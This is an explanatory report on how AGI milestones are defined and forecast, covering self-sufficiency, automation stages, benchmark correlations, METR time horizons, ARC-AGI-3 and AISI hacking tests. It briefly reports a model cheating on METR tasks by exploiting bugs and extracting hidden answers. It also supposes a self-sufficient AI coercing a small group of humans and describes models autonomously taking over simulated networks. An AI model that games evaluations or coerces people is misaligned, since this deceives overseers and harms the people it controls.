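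The self-sufficiency milestone depends on what people have let AI do as well as what it can do. If human crews still ran the power stations, a system capable of running them might not be able to build the necessary robots before the electricity failed. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, self-sufficiency requires both capability and power. Cotra regards this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can, and if someone doubts that, they have found a real disagreement with her about the future.

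In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. In her Planned Obsolescence forecasts for 2026, she gave it a 2.5% chance by the end of the year. She also expects a period when nobody will be sure whether one exists, because AI and robots will do most of the work and it will be unclear whether the few people still working are essential.

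### Cotra and Lee on robots

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks these dates are far too early. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profit margins held them back. He thinks robots that could replace people are much further off, because a human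 hand is full of touch sensors and a human body can work for decades while healing its own small injuries. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots needed.

Cotra replies that companies already make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and that these aren't useful mainly because their "brains" are bad. If AI fixes that, the bodies may be good enough, and one could extrapolate production as people do for solar panels. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives some support to both views. Humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, but from tiny numbers, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

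Much depends on the number of robots required. If production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles every year, the world will have made about 20 million robots after ten doublings. That would be enough for Cotra, who thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but not for Lee. And if the robots break down every week, as Lee fears, many of the 20 million will be out of action at any time.

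They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know the settings and faults of particular machines. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work because automating it would be profitable, and she expects later systems to be better at learning by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for the many small suppliers they depend on. She expects general-purpose robots to do most of the suppliers' work.

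Cotra and Lee disagree less about weaker versions of the milestone. Lee thinks AI could run a society a decade or more before robots can replace people, if humans wearing cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine and up each telephone pole. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track how that number falls. Once it is down to a few thousand, an AI could sustain itself with a small group of people it had coerced or won over.

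They also name evidence that would change their minds. Lee would move his date earlier if humanoid robots became cheap, reliable and numerous, even with poor hands. If companies instead automated 99% of a job with specialised machines and hired someone for the last 1%, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, although she also thinks a superintelligent system might skip robots and design tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. That possibility makes her view harder to test, because slow progress in robotics doesn't count against it. Still, Lee and Cotra agree that robots are relevant evidence, while people arguing over whether a chatbot is AGI rarely agree on what evidence to look for.

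### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's other proposal is to measure how much an industry still needs people. It began as an attempt to improve her own definition of fully automated AI research, which was that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She admits in Planned Obsolescence that the 25% figure was arbitrary, and when AI is only a few years away, a change in definition can double or triple the forecast.

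In every major industry so far, removing all the people would cut output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farming far more productive, but they would produce nothing if nobody drove or repaired them. Cotra names three later stages. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce something in it without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess reached supremacy long ago, because a human who advises a chess program only makes it play worse.

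Suppose an industry produces 100 units a year. Without people it would produce 30, and without AI it would produce 20.

| Test | Requirement | This industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Some output without people | 30 units | Passed |
| Parity | Removing AI costs more than removing people | 80 units against 70 | Passed |
| Cotra's "full automation" | Removing people costs less than 25% | A loss of 70% | Failed |
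| Supremacy | More output without people than with them | 30 units against 100 | Failed |

The industry would have to produce more than 75 units without people to pass the test of full automation, and more than 100 to reach supremacy. The two losses, 70 and 80, add up to more than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive.

The example also shows how little parity may mean. AI matters more than people in this industry, but firing everyone would still be a disaster. The industry could even reach parity without any improvement in AI. Suppose AI alone could always produce 30 units, and people alone could once produce 40. The industry would not have been at parity then, but it would reach parity if the staff forgot how to do the work by hand and their output without AI fell to 20.

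The stages also don't always come in the expected order. Cotra describes her "full automation" as somewhat beyond parity, and it usually would be. But if people and AI could each nearly replace the other, an industry might be able to produce 80 units without people and 90 without AI. It would then pass the 25% test but fail the parity test.

Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. She thinks that at parity there would in effect be millions of researchers instead of thousands, and their work would bring supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's, so production would follow as companies built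 enough robots and other machines. By the time production reached supremacy, people would be a hindrance in any contest with a measurable physical result, such as launching a rocket or mining ore.

AI could reach adequacy in AI research without anyone noticing. Cotra thinks that if AI agents replaced all human researchers today, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. No company will find out, because none would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody would notice the arrival of AGI therefore applies to this milestone too.

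Parity and supremacy are easier to investigate. Companies are unlikely to dismiss their staff to test them, but a company could give some research projects only to people and others only to agents, then compare the results. This trial might overstate what the agents could do alone, because it would not account for any help they still got from human colleagues elsewhere in the company.

### The automated coder

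The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses a narrower milestone called the automated coder. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The exact test is weaker: working alone, the AI has to get as much done as today's human coders would without any AI. In an August 2026 update, the group restates the test as whether the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.

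This is a test of parity. A coding department with the same numbers as the industry in the table would already have an automated coder, even though firing its programmers would cut its output by 70%. Readers who see "full automation of coding" in a headline will probably imagine something much stronger.

The group chose the automated coder as a milestone because of its theory about what happens next. In its model, automated coding lets a company run experiments faster. AI then acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from results, until it matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs human researchers. After that, AI may improve itself very quickly, or progress may slow until companies get more computing power. Someone who thinks, as Narayanan does, that choosing what to build is the hard part could agree on the date of the automated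 coder and still see little significance in the milestone.

The date is also hard to estimate. The group originally extrapolated time horizons but now says it is unclear which horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one assumption about how horizons grow could move its model's date from 2028 to 2049. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own.

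The group now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is currently 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If uplift is now only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, reaching 20 takes almost nine doublings, or about 44 months. The calculation depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well, but it is easy to follow and to dispute.

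A third method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies, and all three give similar dates. The forecasters find this somewhat encouraging, but admit they may have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views. Their dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong.

### Meeting a milestone without its point

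An AI can meet even a clear milestone without having the ability it was meant to indicate. Steve Newman gives an example in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, written when GPT-4 was new. If someone had chosen "the first published book of fiction by an AI" as a sign of literary ability, a simple program called Racter would have met that milestone in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of odd fragments about things like a jackal watching a crow. A publisher was interested only because a computer had written it.

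Newman also warns against testing AI on substitutes for real tasks. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory or reliability that a practising lawyer needs. He recommends measuring AI on real work instead, but people's use of AI can distort that measure. Suppose the score is the percentage of open requests on public software projects that AI can complete. As soon as AI can handle a certain kind of request, people will use it to clear them all, leaving only the ones it can't do, so the score would stay near zero however good AI became. One of his readers suggested counting how many completed requests AI had handled alone, which avoids this problem but can't be used to test a new model.

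Cotra's stages are open to both kinds of failure. A program that kept adjusting a few of a model's settings after everyone had died might make some tiny improvement and so technically meet adequacy, though Cotra could exclude it by requiring progress to continue for years. Parity, much like Newman's list of software requests, changes as people adapt to AI, because workers who rely on a tool may lose the ability to do without it. Self-sufficiency is harder to meet on a technicality. A data centre that ran on solar panels until its chips wore out wouldn't qualify, since the AIs have to replace their hardware and keep growing.

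Software projects show that the problem persists. One of Newman's proposed milestones was a programming project that would take a skilled person a given number of hours, much like the time horizons that METR now measures. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect AI to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research expects AI to succeed half the time on some projects that would take a person years or even decades. These projects need few new ideas, and their results are easy to check. Yet the same article puts the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. If "a year-long software project" were the milestone for AI being able to replace researchers, AI might reach it well before it could replace them.

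Newman thinks only two of his own milestones meet all his standards: excelling in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Even the Putnam is doubtful, because it is an exam with neat questions, like the bar exam he criticises.

### The theory behind a milestone

Choosing a milestone requires some idea of how AI will develop. Cotra puts AI research before AI production because she expects better research to produce systems that learn physical work quickly. Lee expects physical work to remain difficult for decades, so he has less reason to regard automated research as the decisive step. If both are wrong, the important change might come from something neither is tracking.

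The term "AGI" also rests on a theory, either that the important abilities will arrive together or that their combined arrival is what matters. But a specific milestone makes its theory easier to see. A reader can examine why Cotra expects millions of AI researchers to speed up progress, or why Kokotajlo expects coding to come before research taste. A government that tracked only one milestone would still be relying on one theory, so it would do better to track several.

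Specific terms haven't entirely replaced "AGI" even among the people who prefer them. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project said it had basically abandoned the term, except as a vague name for the whole group of milestones. But some of the charts in its August 2026 update still show forecasts of "AGI", defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". Cotra had said that people's eyes glaze over at the phrases "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks", and that people interpret them in very different ways. The AI Futures Project does use a more exact test, which is whether the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation with the resources of a large technology company.

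## Do AI capabilities rise together or unevenly?

AI that can do 95% of remote jobs might arrive a few months or a few decades after AI that can replace a company's programmers. The gap depends largely on whether AI abilities rise together. If they do, AI will meet most definitions of AGI within a short period, and "AGI has arrived" will be a fair summary of what it can do. There will also be better evidence for the view that general intelligence is a real kind, like gold. If abilities rise unevenly, Toner is right that AI will meet some definitions well before others.

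AI capabilities can rise together in several senses. Models that are better at mathematics may also be better at coding, and the two abilities may improve at a similar rate. But neither would mean that AI will reach human level at both in the same year, which a single AGI threshold requires.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

The best evidence that AI abilities go together comes from benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. The research organisation Epoch AI took about 15 benchmarks and measured how similarly each pair ranked the models tested on both. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore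 only a slightly worse guide to its rank in coding than to its rank on another mathematics test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a larger set of scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. The sample covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI used a model's best score when it had several reasoning settings, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar cases. The weighted sum, called the first component, captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

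A second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised this pattern as "Claude", and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other components looked like noise.

People's scores on mental tests follow a similar pattern, with the first component usually accounting for 40% to 60% of the variance. The figure for AI is a little less certain, because filling in missing scores from similar cases probably makes the table look more orderly than it is.

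Epoch AI uses the pattern to turn many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, a, which describes how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

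A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. Researchers can then use the index to compare an old model with a new one even if the two have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

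The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, though its correlation with one of them is only 0.46. High correlations are unsurprising because the index is built from these benchmarks.

Some unevenness also appears when Epoch AI splits the index by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. In software engineering, Fable leads by 167 to 164. These gaps are small. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released 14 months later, at 150, so at that rate three points represent about two months of progress.

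### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves unexplained

The same data can show both a strong common factor and a great deal of unevenness. Suppose many models take two tests, and we rescale the scores on each so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average, is 1. Each test then has a variance of 1, for a total of 2. If the tests correlate at 0.8, adding each model's two scores and dividing by √2 gives a common factor with a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which is 90% of the total.

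Suppose we use a model's score on one test to predict its score on the other. The best prediction is 0.8 times the known score. It accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance on the other test and leaves 36%, so the typical error is √0.36 = 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1 if we guessed the average every time. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats 84% of other models on one test could easily come anywhere from the 35th to the 98th percentile on the other.

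People who focus on the 90% tend to think one number sums up AI ability, while those who focus on the 0.6 tend to disagree. Both calculations are correct. A laboratory deciding which of two models is better overall can rely on the common factor, but a hospital can't safely infer from a model's law score whether it can read scans.

The factor in the real data is weaker than in this example. When there are many tests and every pair correlates equally, the first component's share of the variance is close to the correlation between any two tests. A share of one half therefore means a correlation of about 0.5. Predicting a model's score on one test from its score on another would then leave an error of about 0.87 standard deviations. Predicting it from the model's exact general ability would still leave an error of about 0.71 standard deviations.

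Another problem is that AI has improved so much over time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Suppose that among models released in the same year, two skills are unrelated and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If general progress raises the yearly averages on both tests together, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation across all the years will be 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. The data would show that both skills improved, but not that a developer who improved one would automatically improve the other.

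### Similar trends at different levels

A correlation also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If AI were far better than people at chess and far worse at plumbing, but every new model improved at both, the two abilities would still correlate strongly. To find out whether AI reaches human level at many tasks at about the same time, we need a scale that compares machines with people.

METR's time horizons measure AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. METR then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

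METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software and research to areas including self-driving cars and using computers through a screen. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Gaps between fields matter a great deal for a single threshold, because AI can improve at the same rate in two fields and still reach the threshold two or three years earlier in one of them. Suppose AI's horizon doubles every four months in both fields but is always 100 times shorter in one. The weaker field needs between six and seven doublings to reach the stronger field's current level, which takes about 27 months. If the horizon is 1,000 times shorter, the delay is about 40 months. The delay is longer still if the weaker field's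 horizon doubles more slowly.

Horizons also change a lot with the success rate required. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held at higher rates, GPT-5's horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, which would again mean steady progress from a much lower starting point.

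An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks took people similar amounts of time and came from a narrow range of technical work, so this is good evidence that tasks that are equally demanding for people can be trivial or impossible for a machine.

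### How far to trust the horizons

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR recruited were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

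The best models have also become too capable for the tests to measure reliably. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. METR (2026) found that results were becoming more sensitive to the details of the analysis, and one correction cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, by exploiting bugs and extracting hidden answers, more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

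Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He points to differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a computer can score every result, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. These differences are a strong reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of ordinary office work, but they are weaker evidence against the trend, since AI may also be improving at messier work.

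METR tried to cover more of that work in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

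### Why the unevenness may last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner gives several reasons to expect such gaps to continue. One is that developers can train a model by trial and error only when they have a good way to tell whether it has succeeded. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy that may take years to show results. Toner also gives the example of planning a child's summer, which involves weighing day camps, week-long camps, reviews and friends' plans. This takes no great intellect, but it gives a model no clear score to learn from.

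Recent results fit this explanation. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and a human collaborator had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He said the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same newsletter describes AI as "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one writer's judgement, but it would be hard to score the quality of prose in a way that a computer could check.

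AI capabilities are also uneven because it is easier to give a model the context it needs for some tasks than for others. A programmer can paste an entire program into a model, but much of what people know at work isn't written down. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances through several awkward university websites. Some of the official guidance is out of date, so the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them. A company could perhaps build an AI for that university, but it might have to start again for another university.

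Toner also expects AI to spread faster where everyone wants it to work than where someone is trying to make it fail. Scientists can use a model that is easy to trick, but an army can't. Much work that looks purely mental also depends on physical experience. Her husband, a chemist, could get useful advice by showing his laboratory to an experienced colleague over a video call, but that advice would draw on the colleague's decades of tinkering with equipment.

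Toner thinks AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things and may be very disruptive well before that, so she doesn't conclude from its unevenness that progress will be slow. People who expect the gaps to close often say that AI will automate AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses, and Toner grants that they may be right. But until the gaps close, the order in which abilities arrive could determine who gains power and who loses work. For example, AI that could attack computer networks well before it could defend them would be much more dangerous than AI that learned to do both at once.

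OpenAI's records of its own research show that its AI agents improved at both shorter and longer tasks, but were much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

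In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, while success rates differed by as much as 54 points between kinds of task. Some of that 54-point gap may reflect difficulty, since watching a training run may be easier for people too. The low figure for code is still surprising, because code is text that a model can read and a computer can run. Toner's reasons probably explain the broad differences between fields better than the differences within a field.

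In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in METR's tests in February, yet OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a capable newcomer, who needs more time than someone who already knows the project. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's contractors much longer. This makes the figures easier to reconcile, but it also means that AI is furthest behind people in jobs they have had time to learn.

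### ARC-AGI-3 and learning on the job

ARC Prize, a group that includes Chollet, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test learning directly. The test puts an agent into small grid-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, work out both, and then achieve the goal. Humans can solve every game, and the agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them.

As recently as July 2026, playing the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark looked like an isolated weakness of AI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI found that the harness, the software connecting the model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record when it grew too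 long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older parts of the record, the score on a public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the newer model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories.

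| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was therefore 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize considers the lower score the fair comparison between companies, because every model gets the same interface. It treats the higher score as a measure of what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it. The lower score probably understates how well Astra can learn within a game, since a person who forgot her reasoning after each move and had only her notes would also play badly. Even so, it may be at least as high as an ordinary person's score. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games, though Astra's scores come from a different set.

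With the better harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can't handle anything unfamiliar, and it shows how quickly an obvious gap in ability can close. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

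A game is also shorter than a job. A new employee learns over months which customers complain, which instructions to ignore and which of her own mistakes to watch for, and she still knows these things the following year. Astra kept what it had learned only until the end of a game. Summaries could in principle carry lessons from one week to the next, but under the ten-ability score such methods count as a workaround for missing memory, and nobody has shown that they can replace years of experience.

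Direct evidence about learning on the job comes mostly from small trials with older models. Toner describes one in which Google's Gemini ran an online T-shirt shop. Gemini reported several technical faults in the website, but almost all of them came from its clicking in the wrong place, and it never identified the cause. In another trial, Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. It invented an address for receiving payments and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Newer models would probably avoid many of these mistakes. But TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents in late 2026 still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that people often had to correct work that looked finished.

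### Tests that developers choose and train for

Benchmark scores might rise together because one underlying ability drives them all, so a company that improves it gets a model that is better at everything. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" possibility. Scores might also rise together because developers work on everything at once, which Epoch AI calls the "contingent" possibility. Coding, mathematics and office work would then each need separate effort, but companies would pay for all three because customers want them.

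Both possibilities produce nearly the same correlations. A school that drilled its pupils in every subject would get better results in history and chemistry each year, even if studying history didn't help them with chemistry. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, though companies might be buying more data than they need.

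The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Researchers like tests that a computer can mark, and a test on which the best models do badly gets more attention than one they do well on. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that an index Anthropic uses to measure its progress may exaggerate real improvement because the tasks are easy to verify. If judgement, tact and long experience hardly appear in any benchmark, a strong common factor shows only that the abilities people test are correlated.

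*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ. The size of a step on either scale depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, so a rise from 150 to 160 needn't be the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. The index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to ability but not identical to it. We can still use it to judge which models are generally stronger, but no point on it automatically corresponds to AGI.

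### Results that would favour each side

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. If they did, even among models released within a few months of one another, that would be good evidence for a deep common ability. If those models' scores were unrelated to the general factor, the contingent view would be more plausible. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unlike it.

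An experiment inside an AI company would be more convincing. The company could train a model further on mathematics and code alone, then test it on event planning or office politics. Large gains would mean that abilities spread from one field to another, and people could treat progress on checkable tasks as a sign of progress elsewhere. If the gains were small, people would have to forecast each ability separately. Epoch AI adds that if abilities rise together only because companies work on each one, broad improvement can continue only while companies have the money for all that work, so a fall in investment would probably leave the least profitable abilities behind.

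For definitions of AGI, the size of the gaps between abilities matters more than their cause. Companies might bring every ability to human level at about the same time by working hard enough on each, even without a deep factor, and a real deep factor might still leave some abilities years behind. The simplest thing to track is the delay between AI reaching human level at checkable tasks and at tasks of similar length that need judgement. A single threshold will become a better summary of AI's abilities if that delay shrinks from years to months, and a worse one if models keep doubling their time horizons on software tasks while METR's staff still find no use for the tests those models design.

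## Which capabilities and risks a single threshold leaves out

An AI that can't design a useful test of another AI may still be able to break into a company's computers. It wouldn't count as AGI, so anyone who asks only about that threshold may feel safer than they should.

### A simulated company network

Hacking is the clearest case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test how far a model can take an attack without help. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

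In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two Mythos Preview versions could be luck, but the newer one also took over a second network that the older one had never finished.

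Both networks are easier targets than a well-run company's network. Nobody defends them during the attack, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access.

Still, a 30% success rate is much more useful to an attacker than to an employer. At that rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker who tried 1,000 similar networks once each could expect to take over about 300. Failed attempts would alert a company that was watching, so these figures apply only to careless targets, but there are many of them. Marcus's definition of AGI requires human-level reliability, so it would exclude a system that fails 70% of the time, even though such a system could do a lot of damage.

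Deciding whether Mythos Preview was AGI would have helped very little here. The ten-ability score has no item for hacking, and a model with GPT-5's zero for long-term memory would fall short of 100% however many networks it could take over. Even if everyone had agreed that the model was AGI, a hospital's IT staff wouldn't have known what to do about it. AISI's results lead to specific advice, such as installing security updates promptly, controlling who has access and keeping good logs.

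Asking about one ability also makes it easier to see how fast it is changing. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

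Later models are better still. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

The danger also depends on who can use a model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was due for release in July 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found it significantly worse at hacking than the best recent models. Defenders would want to know when an open-weight model catches up, because its developer can't withdraw it after release. That could happen well before or well after AGI arrives.

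Some people doubt that these results matter much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is good evidence that disaster doesn't automatically follow when a model reaches a certain score. It is weaker evidence that the ability is harmless, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and companies may have fixed some flaws first.

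### Biology on the screen and in the laboratory

In biology, high scores led people to expect more from beginners using AI than those beginners could do. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts in early 2025 at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Someone who heard that might assume that anyone with o3 could do a virologist's work.

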